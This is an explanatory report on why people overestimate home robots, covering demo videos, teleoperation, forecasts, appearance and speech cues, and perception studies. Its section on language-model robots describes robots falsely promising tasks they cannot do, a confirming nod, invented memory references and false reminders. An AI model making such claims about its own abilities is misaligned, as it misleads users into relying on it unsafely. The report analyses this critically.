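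This is progress on unfamiliar rooms and objects, but not on unfamiliar chores, because Figure had already trained the robot to do all three chores elsewhere. If each chore succeeded 56% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all three about 18% of the time (0.56³). In the earlier worked example, leaving a robot unchecked made sense only above 95% reliability. At 56%, it makes sense only if a failure is less than about 2.3 times as bad as having to check (1 ÷ 0.44). A badly folded towel probably meets that condition, but toys left at the top of the stairs don't.

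### What a demonstration video leaves out

Viewers can discount a robot in a film as fiction, but a company video shows a real machine at work. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Goldberg said that viewers don't know whether the footage has been sped up, whether a person is behind the scenes, or whether the makers arranged the room so that the robot would succeed that time. Newman adds in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

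If a company films a robot until it gets a clean run, the video can hide how often the robot fails. A robot that succeeds 9% of the time, like the weaker version in Figure's test, has a 61% chance of at least one success in ten takes (1 − 0.91¹⁰) and a 94% chance in thirty. One that succeeds 56% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten. Either robot can produce the same flawless, undoctored minute of video. A viewer who doesn't know the number of takes learns that the robot can do the task but almost nothing about how often it succeeds, which she needs to know to decide whether to check its work.

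Releasing more footage helps only partly. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the 30 homes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) describes clips in which the robot takes about a minute and a half to tidy a room, including a retry after one missed grasp, and over five minutes to fold four towels. If every successful trial had taken a minute and a half, the 237 successes alone would have lasted almost six hours. So the four hours are probably a selection too, although a far more useful one than a single clip. A buyer can learn more from the published success rate than from any of the footage.

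Playback speed also affects how capable a robot looks. The robot needed more than 75 seconds for each of those towels, which would look like about 19 seconds at four times normal speed. A robot's speed determines how much of a house it can clean in a one-hour visit, so viewers of sped-up footage will overestimate that amount. Speeding up a video is not always deceptive, though. One of Tau's sped-up clips shows a robot getting out of a minivan, which few people would want to watch in real time.

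A prepared room is harder to spot than fast playback, because it looks like any other tidy room. The makers can choose a towel that the robot grips well and remove a rug that it trips on. Figure's staff also prepared their rooms, placing the objects before each trial. This made the test fairer, because an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of the objects had appeared in the data for the three chores.

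Teleoperation changes the meaning of a video most, because it makes a person's judgement look like the machine's. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a robot race in which one humanoid finished an obstacle course with four engineers working around it. Two supported a frame that would catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. Spectators could see these engineers, but at stage demonstrations the operators stayed out of sight, and Just Tech argues that this made the performance look autonomous. Control can also be divided between robot and operator in ways that a viewer would struggle to guess. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* recounts a reporter's 2025 visit to 1X, where NEO walked through the rooms by itself while a technician guided its hands and spoke for it.

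A video of a teleoperated robot still shows that its arms are strong enough and its fingers precise enough for the job when a person controls them. A Tau customer pays for the robot and the operator together, so her belief that "it can wipe the counter" may be true of the service but not of the robot alone. Her mistake starts to matter when the company withdraws the operator, or when she buys a similar robot without one.

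### Disclosure, and what viewers make of it

The NEO launch shows that even a partly labelled video can confuse viewers. When the Wall Street Journal tested the robot, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Morning Brew (2025) reported that none of the tasks in that test was autonomous. Reacting to the Journal's video, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had labelled two scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes, as the robot's own work. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything the launch video presented as AI was fully autonomous. If so, the labels were accurate, but viewers had to notice them and work out that the unlabelled scenes might involve a person.

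Token Runner quotes 1X's website as saying that "NEO works autonomously by default" and that customers can schedule a 1X employee to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know. Strictly, "by default" describes how the robot runs when nobody has booked an operator, not how many chores it can do. A novice could easily take it to mean that NEO does most chores alone, which was not true in October 2026.

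Token Runner also counted how ten videos by robot makers described their robots' autonomy, as of 28 October 2026. Three stated that the robot was autonomous, one gave a partial label, and five did not say. Token Runner did not classify the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. The sample is weak evidence about the industry because it covers only six makers. Figure made all three videos labelled autonomous, and Boston Dynamics made three of the five without a label. Labelling can also vary within a company. Unitree, a Chinese maker, marked one post in September as fully autonomous but put no such label on the launch of its H2-X robot, which had 14.7 million impressions. The classification is Token Runner's own and is based on what the companies stated, which does not establish who was controlling the robots.

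Gatsby, another San Francisco company, began selling robot home cleanings for $150 without fully explaining what a remote operator can see or whether the company stores the video, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

Viewers may not be able to tell from a video whether a person is steering the robot, and even people in the industry ask. When Figure posted a video of a robot tidying a living room, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is building a rival humanoid, publicly asked whether it involved remote operation, though a competitor has other reasons to ask. Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores* reports that Adcock answered that it was fully autonomous. Researchers sometimes count on people not noticing a hidden operator, as in the small trust study described earlier.

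A robot may still impress people who know that someone is operating it. In September 2024, the filmmaker Jason Carman had a remotely operated NEO in his home for two days. It made coffee, told a joke and handed him an egg, a moment he recalled as "very monumental" in Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*. Being moved by the robot doesn't mean he thought it could have picked up the egg by itself, and nobody asked him what he thought it could do without an operator.

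None of these accounts measured viewers' beliefs before and after they learned of an operator, so they don't show how much disclosure corrects those beliefs. To test this, researchers could show several groups the same teleoperated video, with either no label, a small caption or a plain statement at the start, and ask each group how often in a hundred tries the robot would succeed alone. They should also ask about a chore that was not in the video, because a viewer might accept that a person guided the dishwashing and still assume that the robot can do the laundry.

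### How fast home robots will improve

A novice also hears forecasts, and they differ by a decade or more.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Humanoids match human-level ability in 2026 | Newsroom America |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Possible public sales of the Optimus humanoid by the end of 2027 | Newsroom America |
| Alexander Koch, Tau | No more remote technicians from around 2028 or 2029 | CBS News |
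| Zornitsa Todorova, analyst at Barclays | At least five years to meaningful adoption | CBS News |
| Ken Goldberg, Berkeley | Another decade before robots clean homes effectively | CBS News |
| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics | Ten years before robots do useful work in homes | Newsroom America |

The earliest predicted dates come from people who sell robots or the chips that run them. Huang's forecast runs to the end of 2026, and 56% on three practised chores is far below human-level housework. Hurst's company also makes humanoids, but its deployed robots do simple jobs such as moving bins, so he has less to lose than 1X does by doubting home robots.

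The disagreement is mainly about whether training a large network on ever more data, the method behind chatbots, will also work for robots. Hurst calls that premise fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that the approaches that succeeded with language do not work for robotics. At Davos in January 2026, he said that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. He has also pointed out that by the age of four, a child has taken in 50 times more data than the largest language models.

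Figure's results are evidence against the strongest version of this view. The jump from 9% to 56% came from prior training on human behaviour alone, and 爱范儿 reports that performance rose predictably as the amount of that data grew, much as it does in language models. Data may not stay scarce either. Figure says it collects about 35 minutes of new human experience every second, which would add up to four years of continuous recording in about 17 hours. But most of this data shows other people moving their hands, while a child learns from what happens when she moves her own. The 56% result suggests that such experience transfers usefully to a robot, but it doesn't show that the improvement will continue to 95%, where the remaining failures may be rarer and stranger.

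Evidence of robots doing entirely new chores is weaker. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company said it had not trained the model to do. The model seemed to be combining familiar skills into a new one, which is called compositional generalisation. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data that might explain the result. Even a developer can be unsure whether its own robot has practised a task, so viewers cannot tell from a video.

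Sceptics have underestimated progress too. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Scientific American interviewed the designer of a test that robots beat within months. For example, a robot can spread peanut butter by visually estimating how hard the knife is pressing into the bread, which worked far better than he had expected. But he still thinks humanoids are hard to make safe, because balancing on two legs takes so much energy, and he prefers robots on a wheeled base.

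Forecasts can mislead a buyer even when the forecaster is careful. In the same reply to Brownlee, Børnich hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026" but promised only what already worked. Someone who paid the $200 deposit for NEO may remember that hope better than the limits of his promise. Companies also can't always tell buyers exactly what their robots can do today. Koch told CBS News that Tau was still testing its robots and was "not entirely sure" where the limits were.

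## How looks, voice and fluent language suggest abilities a robot lacks

Once a robot is in the room, a novice no longer depends on films or company videos. She can look at its hands, listen to it talk and infer what it can probably do. A familiar feature, such as a face, makes her think of a person. A person can remember her name, tell a full cup from an empty one and carry a tray without tilting it, so she assumes the robot can too.

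Inferring one ability from another works well with people because human abilities occur together. An adult who can discuss last night's basketball can almost certainly also take out the rubbish. But engineers build a robot's abilities separately, so a machine with a pleasant voice may be unable to grip a cup. Novices go wrong when they assume the robot has the other abilities a person would have.

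### What a robot's body promises

The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that "the visual appearance of a robot makes a promise about what it can do." He gives two examples from his own companies, which have sold robots in large numbers. The Roomba vacuum cleaner is a flat disk, which correctly suggests that it can't climb a step or clean a window. The PackBot, a remote-controlled military robot, looks able to cross rough ground because it has tracks like a miniature tank's. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, PackBots drove up rubble-covered staircases in the wrecked reactor buildings.

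Drawing on his experience of selling robots, Brooks warns companies against making a robot look more capable than it is. Impressive looks may attract investors, but they will disappoint customers. His warning concerns customers who have already discovered what the robot can't do, whereas over-trust is a danger for those who haven't. A humanoid's limits are harder to discover because its arms and head suggest that it can do nearly every chore, while a disk-shaped robot appears to be made for only one.

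Researchers can study what a robot's design suggests by asking people what the robot reminds them of. *Singing the Body Electric* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2024) used a dataset of 165 social robots, with pictures of each robot, hand-coded features such as height, and the three metaphors that people most often chose for it. Some metaphors were general, like "a dog" or "a kiosk", and others were characters such as Rosie the Robot from *The Jetsons*. About 30 people had also rated their expectations of each robot on scales from −3 to 3.

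Dennler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict these ratings and compared its errors with those from guessing the average rating for every robot. For competence, guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.176. Using the pictures reduced the error by about a third, to 0.119. Using the metaphors alone gave 0.163, which was not a significant improvement.

That result seems to count against the idea that people infer abilities from a familiar kind of being, but the statistical model received only the words, which a language model had converted into numbers. Dennler and colleagues suggest that such numbers may contain little of what people know about physical contact with, say, a dog. They also cite a more direct test, in which researchers described identical chatbots to users as belonging to different categories, such as "a toddler" or "a trained professional". The category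 changed how warm and competent the chatbot seemed, although a chatbot has no physical abilities for users to judge.

The same figures suggest that looks have a limited effect on how competent people expect a robot to be. Guessing the average works well only when the ratings are close together. An error of 0.176 means that a typical robot's competence rating was about 0.4 points from the average (√0.176), on a scale six points wide. For tactile interaction, the typical distance was about 1.2 points (√1.42). People thus expected fairly similar competence from most robots, even though they expected very different physical contact from them.

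Kopecka and Such (2025) found something similar in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. In November 2023 they showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a one-armed Toyota robot (about 10 out of 100 for human-likeness in a standard database); Nao, a small humanoid (46); or Nadine, a robot made to look like a woman (97). Participants read that the robot had done various chores by itself and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each. The explanations implied mental capacities such as knowing, wanting or perceiving in 64% of cases for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. When participants described the robots in three words of their own, "intelligent" and its synonyms came up 12 times for the Toyota robot, 5 for Nao and 9 for Nadine.

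People gave mostly mental explanations even for a robot that looks nothing like a person, and a nearly perfect human likeness added only ten percentage points. The 64% does not mean that people overestimated the Toyota robot, because Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a sign of perception, and any robot that restocks a fridge must somehow detect that. They also introduced the robots as autonomous, which may have raised all three figures.

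A humanlike body can also change how people speak to a robot. In *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025), people at a conference used more complex language with ERICA, a robot that looks very human, than with less humanlike robots. The researchers suggest that people assumed ERICA could understand it. If so, the assumption could itself lead to failures, because longer and more tangled sentences are harder for a robot to understand.

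### A robot that talks about basketball

Speech is a stronger cue than a face, because a robot that speaks seems to be thinking. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, tested whether speech also makes a robot seem better at physical work. They recruited 225 people online and kept the 186 who correctly answered control questions about the study's videos and had not taken part in an earlier study with this robot. Most were novices, and participants rated their previous interaction with robots at an average of 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 7.

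Each participant watched two of eight videos. In every video, a robot entered a kitchen, took a meal out of a microwave beside an actor who was washing dishes, and left. In half of them, it dropped the meal and carried on as if nothing had happened. The robot either warned the actor about its movements ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted to him about a basketball game, did both, or stayed silent. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether the robot could do 14 physical tasks, which ranged from wiping surfaces to laundry and child care, and 11 social ones, such as understanding what they were talking about.

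The robot's social score was much higher when it spoke (4.92 against 2.02). Its physical score also rose, from 4.35 to 4.74, even though speech added nothing to what its arms could do. That 0.39-point rise is nearly a third of the 1.27-point gap between robots that delivered the meal and robots that dropped it.

Viewers gave even the silent robot a score of 4.35, which is above the middle of the scale, for a list of tasks that includes child care. They had only seen it fetch one meal or drop it. Cha and colleagues used videos partly because the real robot could not reliably fetch even the meal. Speech therefore seems to have raised expectations that were already too high.

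The kind of speech mattered as well:

| Robot's speech | Physical score after success | Physical score after failure | Chosen as more capable after success | Chosen as more capable after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 5.59 | 3.93 | 79% | 29% |
| Warnings | 5.18 | 4.14 | 66% | 31% |

The last two columns show how often participants picked that robot as the more physically capable of the two they had watched. Small talk raised a robot's score more than warnings did when the robot succeeded, but the order was reversed when it failed. Participants' comments suggest a reason for the reversal. Some found it odd that a robot could chat about sport but not acknowledge that it had just dropped a meal. Others felt that the warnings "revealed its limitations", so they were less surprised when it dropped one.

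The reversal is the less certain part of the result. Cha and colleagues found no significant interaction between the type of speech and success, and a gap of 0.21 points after failure could easily be due to chance. The study also compared small talk with warnings, so it can't show that a chatty robot that drops the meal looks worse than a silent one that does the same. The published tests imply at least 380 ratings, but 186 people giving two ratings each would produce only 372. The 0.39-point effect is large enough relative to its uncertainty that a few extra ratings would hardly matter, but it comes from a single set of videos in which both sides of the conversation were scripted.

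Other social behaviour may also suggest abilities a robot lacks. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), some people whose robot performed badly but paid close attention to them still trusted its judgement, and they gave social and emotional reasons for their trust.

Cha and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, in which people fail to recognize a real improvement. They showed participants videos of the same microwave task at two speeds, one lasting 2.3 minutes and the other 1.15. The faster robot was well beyond the state of the art at the time. Participants noticed the difference in speed, but the average physical score rose only from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not a significant change. One participant said the robot was "still not fast enough".

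This is weak evidence that people overlook progress. The study kept only 14 of its 20 participants, and the reported test has 25 degrees of freedom, which does not fit a comparison within 14 people. The rise of 0.34 points is almost as large as the 0.39 that speech produced among 186 people, so the two studies differ more in sample size than in effect. The participants may also have been right, because the questions were about which tasks the robot could do and, as one participant pointed out, moving faster doesn't help a robot do other tasks. Talking about basketball doesn't help either, but it raised the score in the larger study.

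### One request, from microphone to arm

Cha and colleagues had to write their robot's small talk in advance. A robot connected to a large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce fluent language, can chat about almost anything without a script.

*Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024) describes how talking robots worked before language models. One component turned speech into text, a second matched the text to a request the designers had foreseen, a third chose the reply, and a fourth spoke it. A language model can replace the second and third components, which improves the conversation but removes a useful clue to what the robot can do. When an older robot failed to understand a request, the user had often reached the limit of what its designers had prepared it for. A robot with a language model replies even when it lacks the skill to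 do what the user asks.

Suppose a visitor asks a mobile robot, which carries a Nao robot to speak for it, "Can you put the big red box on the shelf?" Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues (2025) built a large language model system for this robot and describe each component in *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction*.

Speech-recognition software transcribes the visitor's words and, after three seconds of silence, passes the text to the language model. At a noisy convention, the software sometimes mistook background noise for speech, and the robot answered questions nobody had asked. The model receives only the text, where a misheard word looks the same as a correct one.

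Other programs turn the camera images into a short description of the scene and a list of objects with their positions. At a public demonstration, visitors kept asking about the colour, shape and size of objects, but the system had no information about these. For the invented request, the list might therefore include two boxes without indicating which is big or red.

The system then sends the transcript and the list to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions on what robot it is controlling and which commands it can use, such as speaking, nodding, shaking the head and carrying out a task. The model returns a few lines of code made up of those commands, and a final component runs them on the robot.

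The robot can easily make a false promise here because its speech command accepts any sentence, while its movement commands work only for movements that engineers have programmed. The model can make the robot say "Yes, I'll put the big red box on the shelf" even if none of its commands could lift a box. The system signals an error if the code fails to run, but code that contains a false sentence runs normally. The published instructions also require a nod whenever the model's answer contains "Yes". To a visitor, the nod would seem to confirm what the robot said, although it adds no information about the box or the arm.

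The care-home Pepper's false reminders were a failure of this kind. Newer robots can reduce some of these problems. For instance, a model that processes the camera image directly can usually identify a box as red. But the robot can still tell a user it will lift the box if nothing checks its replies against what it can do.

In some robots, the component that talks doesn't control the arm. In *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025), 58 people assembled a structure from plastic pipes with the help of an industrial robot arm. The software scanned their speech for key words, such as a colour and "pipe", and ran a fixed program to fetch the right piece. For half the participants, a language model added small talk. When one of them asked the arm how many tasks it had completed that day, it replied that it wasn't sure but it felt like they had accomplished a lot together. Someone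 who hears that might expect the arm to understand "another one like the last", but that phrase contains neither a colour nor the word "pipe", so the keyword search would miss it.

In a study by Pineda and colleagues, all 29 people who worked with a chatty robot arm responded to its small talk, and they reported more rapport with it than the other participants did. The researchers also measured boredom and willingness to work with the robot again, but not what people thought it could do.

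*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday social situations, also treats speech, gestures and memory as separate commands. Its training data include a memory search before any line that depends on a fact from outside the conversation. A robot that skipped the search could still say "as you told me last week", and it would sound the same to the listener.

Designers can reduce the risk by telling the language model what the robot's body can't do. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, examined the instructions in ten studies of robots with language models. Nine of the ten gave the robot an identity and six gave it a task, but none stated the limits of its body or senses. The sample was selective, so it can't show how common the omission is. A prompt from outside the sample, in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* by Volf and Frederiksen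 (2026), begins, "You are a friendly, funny and social robot that loves having conversations!" The robot was an animated face on a laptop, but the prompt didn't tell the model that it couldn't, for example, shake hands.

Even a model with an accurate list of what is in the room may produce a plan for an impossible task. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on household tasks in two simulated environments. The hardest version replaced everything in the scene with objects from an unrelated one, so a model might have to plan a load of laundry in a room with only a table and a plate. The correct answer was to produce no plan. In one of the environments, 57% of the objects the worst model mentioned were not in the scene, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the best. Some models substituted another object, such as turning on the shower when told to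 turn on a washing machine that wasn't there.

These were written plans rather than promises to a user, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. But the worst result came from a small model, and small models are the easiest to run on a robot's own computer. So a buyer can't assume that the model behind her robot's voice is as good as the chatbot on her phone.

Language models can also generate text claiming abilities they lack when no robot is involved. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) examines invented conversations about violence, in which a model's reply may include a claim that it can protect someone. The study covers only the models' replies and does not address whether a frightened person would believe them.

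### Have language models raised expectations of robots?

Fluent language may raise people's expectations of robots in two ways. First, a robot's own fluent speech may make people expect more of that robot. To test this, researchers need to compare the same body with and without a language model and ask people what that body can do. The recent studies come close to this test but leave out an important part of it. Second, people who use chatbots may expect more of any robot, even before it speaks. To test this, researchers need to compare chatbot users with non-users.

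Rüppel and colleagues compared scripted speech with a language model on the same robot. The robot told 29 participants to put a tool in a box but did not make clear which box, so they could ask or guess. The scripted robot answered questions by repeating the instruction, while the language model composed a new answer. Among the 21 people who asked something and got a reply, the two versions did not differ significantly in usability. People were more confident with the language model, at 5.6 against 4.4 on a 7-point scale (p = 0.039).

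The question was about participants' confidence in their own performance of the task, not in the robot, so their extra confidence may not show inflated trust. It is also impossible to tell whether that confidence was justified, because the researchers accepted either box as correct. One participant's complaint about the scripted version is perhaps more revealing: "The robot did only repeat what he said before." Repetition is irritating, but it shows users that the robot has nothing more to offer.

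*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) reports a clearer difference between scripted and generated speech in an assistant that talks to drivers. People rated the ChatGPT version as more competent (5.03 against 4.29), but the difference in warmth was not significant. The higher competence rating may be accurate, because an assistant that can answer more questions is more competent at conversation. It would be a sign of over-trust if drivers also thought the assistant could see the road better, but the rating doesn't distinguish that belief from a judgment of its conversational ability.

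Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, conclude that the language model, and not just the robot's body, raised people's expectations. They gave 32 people the same language model, GPT-3.5, as a text chatbot, as a voice behind a screen and as a Pepper robot. In interviews, some participants said that Pepper's gestures did not live up to its conversation. One found the combination of high-quality talk and random movements "kind of creepy". Five imagined it using its arms to demonstrate how to make a drink. Another, who was inventing a story with it, felt uneasy because it seemed so smart that it "might remember this".

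In these remarks, people infer other abilities from the robot's speech, including memory from clever talk. The study can't establish that the language model caused this, because every version used one and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, there was no robot without one for comparison. People might have expected better gestures from Pepper anyway, because it has arms. Pepper's intelligence ratings also did not differ significantly from those of the text and voice versions.

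A body may even lower people's opinion of a language model. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares two groups who used the same system, an earlier group online and a later one that followed its spoken instructions for wiring a lamp in a physical set-up. The physical group rated the system lower for trust and competence (4.87 against 5.74) but about as helpful. They also had to handle real wires and remember what the system had said. Because the comparison involves different groups at different times, it can't separate the effect of the robot's body from that of a harder task.

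People may also not notice how good the language model is. Volf and Frederiksen had 19 people chat for two minutes each with three versions of their animated face, which ran on models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Participants did not rate the largest model significantly more intelligent than the smallest. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and small talk reveals little of what a large model can do better. But the result is consistent with the concern that people will credit a small model with abilities that only a large one has if both sound equally intelligent.

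Research on chatbots partly supports this mechanism. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 conversations. When a chatbot seemed competent, they trusted it more, found it more useful, and felt closer and more similar to it. Their impression of its competence thus affected how they judged it in other respects. However, none of these judgements was about physical skill, which is what matters for robots.

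Other work only states the effect. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), for example, says in its review of earlier research that the spread of language models can influence what users expect of a robot. Combining the existing studies would not help much either, because their set-ups and measures vary widely. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this when they reviewed 86 of them in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, and they also found the field largely exploratory.

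Both claims therefore remain assumptions, though the first is reasonable. Cha and colleagues showed that a few scripted lines about basketball can make a robot seem better at housework, and a language model can produce such lines endlessly. But their viewers saw the videos in 2015 or earlier, when machines that could chat were rare. Viewers today know that a free app can do it, so they should infer less from the same conversation about how advanced the robot is. The effect could have grown as the speech improved or shrunk as talking machines became common.

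Repeating the 2015 experiment would help to settle this. Researchers could use the same 14 physical tasks and show one robot silent, with scripted speech, and with a language model. They could recruit daily chatbot users and people who have never used one, and ask both for ratings before and after the robot speaks.

### Users who have learned to expect mistakes

Chatbot users might also be the more cautious group when they listen to a talking robot, because they have seen a chatbot invent a book or insist on a wrong date. *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises earlier chatbot research that points this way. Experienced users tend to understand more accurately what a chatbot can do and to be more critical of it, while less experienced users may credit it with more intelligence and risk disappointment later.

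There are hints of this with robots too. In Volf and Frederiksen's study, people who used AI more frequently tended to rank the largest model higher for intelligence (a correlation of magnitude 0.62). They may have learned to notice differences that others miss. However, the analysis was exploratory and included only 19 people.

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) tested 34 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Each had four short interactions with a two-armed robot that answered questions about a university building and accepted a package. Either a hidden person or a language model chose the robot's words, and after each interaction the participant guessed which. They were right in 71 of 136 cases, or 52%, which is no better than chance. They mistook a person for an AI 50 times, but an AI for a person only 15 times.

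Altogether, participants answered "AI" in 103 of the 136 cases. They often gave slow replies as the reason, and they associated AI with stiff, formal language. People who see AI this way are unlikely to be very impressed by it. However, participants were judging who was speaking, and they were not asked whether the robot would drop the package.

The language model's errors don't seem to have helped participants recognize it as an AI, although Hriscu and colleagues suggest that they did. Participants correctly identified it in six of the eight interactions (75%) in which it answered a question that its documents did not cover, compared with 53 of all 68 interactions it controlled (78%). Even regular chatbot users may therefore not notice when a robot makes something up.

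Experience with chatbot mistakes may also fail to protect users from over-trusting robots. A chatbot's mistakes are mostly wrong statements, so a careful user learns to check names, dates and sums. She does not learn how often a robot's grip slips or whether it can detect that a plate is hot. She may doubt what a robot says about a soup recipe but still trust it to carry the bowl.

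## What people believe a robot can see and hear

A robot's face and voice may give people a general idea of how capable it is, but they sometimes also need to know what it has noticed at a given moment. Suppose a woman carrying a pan of hot oil has to pass a robot that is wiping the kitchen counter. The robot will probably keep its arm still until she has gone by if it has noticed her, but otherwise she should wait.

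Thellman and Ziemke (2021), in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, describe the difficulty of judging a robot's perceptual beliefs as peculiar to robots. A perceptual belief is what a robot knows about its surroundings through its sensors. "Belief" here means only that the robot acts on some information and lacks other information, not that it has a mind. People also predict each other's actions by judging what the other person knows. A driver who sees a child chasing a ball assumes that the child hasn't seen the car, and brakes. This works because the driver and the child have much the same senses. A robot's senses may differ from ours in ways that its body doesn't show. It might use a ceiling camera to detect what happens behind it, or have a laser scanner that misses a glass door. Thellman and Ziemke argue that people who misjudge what a robot knows have trouble talking to it about objects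 and adapting to events around it.

### A ball behind a curtain

The same two researchers, from Linköping University in Sweden, had already tested how well people make such guesses. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) used a method from child psychology called the false-belief task with 155 adults, most in their twenties.

Participants watched a video in which the robot Pepper faced two baskets. Someone put a ball in the basket on the viewer's left, pulled a curtain in front of Pepper, silently moved the ball to the right basket and then asked Pepper where it was. Viewers will expect Pepper to point left if they think it missed the move, and right if they think it saw the move. People often glance at the arm they expect to move, so an eye tracker can record their prediction without anyone asking for it. In a practice video without the curtain, 20 of the 22 people who glanced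 at an arm looked at the correct one, so they evidently assumed that the robot could see.

Thirty people saw the version with a blackout curtain. Of the 13 who glanced at an arm, 11 looked left, so most assumed that the curtain blocked the robot's view as it would block a person's. Another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. If they had also assumed that the robot saw as a person does, nearly all should have looked right. Only six of ten did, which is no better than chance.

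The robot in the videos was not actually seeing anything, so neither group was wrong about a real ability. The blackout result shows what people assume by default. That assumption is correct for an ordinary camera and would mislead people only about a robot that could detect what was behind the curtain in some other way. The shower-curtain result suggests that people are less sure about robot eyesight than the blackout result implies, but ten glances are too few to establish much. Four out of ten looking left is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

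All of these experiments share that weakness. On average, only 38% of participants in a trial made a glance that the researchers could score. Someone who has no idea which arm will move has little reason to look at either, so the method may mostly count people with definite expectations.

Thellman and Ziemke then let the same 60 people watch more trials, in which the robot pointed as if it could see through the blackout curtain but not through the shower curtain. Predictions improved quickly:

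| Trial | Scorable glances | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

The first figure is well below 50% because the robot's supposed eyesight was the reverse of a human's. Only two of the 13 people in the blackout group predicted that it would see through the curtain, and four of the ten in the other group predicted that it wouldn't. Most of the improvement came from seeing the robot answer once, and the later changes are too small to interpret with so few glances.

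Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unusual senses by watching it. That may be right, but participants could have predicted the robots' behavior equally well with a simpler rule. The robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to the basket with the ball, and the other one always pointed to the empty basket. Participants could have learned either pattern without considering what the robot could see. Researchers could test this by replacing the curtain with a wooden screen and checking whether people still predicted correctly. Learning would also be slower in a home, where a robot seldom shows so clearly whether it saw something.

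Telling people about the robot's senses had a less certain effect. Another 65 people watched a blackout video, a shower-curtain video and one with sounds. About half first read an on-screen sentence, for example that the robot "CANNOT see through structures that are transparent to humans". They predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) for those who read nothing. The difference was not significant (p = 0.106), and Thellman and Ziemke suggest that giving people such information before they first meet a robot might have limited value.

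A more hopeful reading is possible, because the difference of 19 percentage points was measured with so few glances that the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 40 points. In the blackout trial alone, the sentence raised correct predictions by 42 points (p = 0.020), although this narrowly misses the stricter threshold researchers usually apply when they make three comparisons. The information was also strange. Within a few minutes, participants read that a robot could see through opaque things, then that it could not see through transparent ones, and finally that it could not see through opaque things either, while the robot looked the same each time. It is much easier for a buyer to believe a single statement that her robot sees only the middle of the table.

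### The rattling containers

In the experiment on hearing, the blackout curtain stayed, but the containers made distinctive sounds when someone opened them or dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain could have followed the ball by ear. Pepper would have had to pick up the sounds, connect each one with a container and realise that this answered the question about the ball. Of the thirty people who watched, eight glanced at an arm, and all eight looked at the same one.

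The paper contradicts itself about what a glance to the left meant. It first explains that such a glance means the viewer thinks the robot could not hear the ball move, but then interprets eight glances to the left as showing that people thought it could. The second interpretation recurs throughout the discussion, so "left" is probably a slip for "right". If so, people were willing to credit Pepper with quite sophisticated hearing. But this rests on eight glances, and even a unanimous result from eight people is compatible with a true share of believers as low as 63%.

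The assumption would be wrong for many talking robots. In *The World According to a Social Robot*, Sievers (2026) connected a Pepper robot to a model that handles both language and images. The model received speech only as text, along with a photograph. The robot that Rüppel and colleagues built also passed speech to its model only as text. A rattling lid or a smoke alarm isn't speech, so the model would have no information about it. If someone asks such a robot "Can you hear that?", it may give a friendly answer that isn't based on the sound at all.

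Thellman and Ziemke think these findings would hold for other robots and for live encounters. They cite two decades of research in which people reasoned about beliefs in much the same way whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a real person. But the analogy with robots is imperfect, because people assume that a doll in a story has human senses, whereas they don't know what a robot can sense. A robot without a face gives them even fewer clues.

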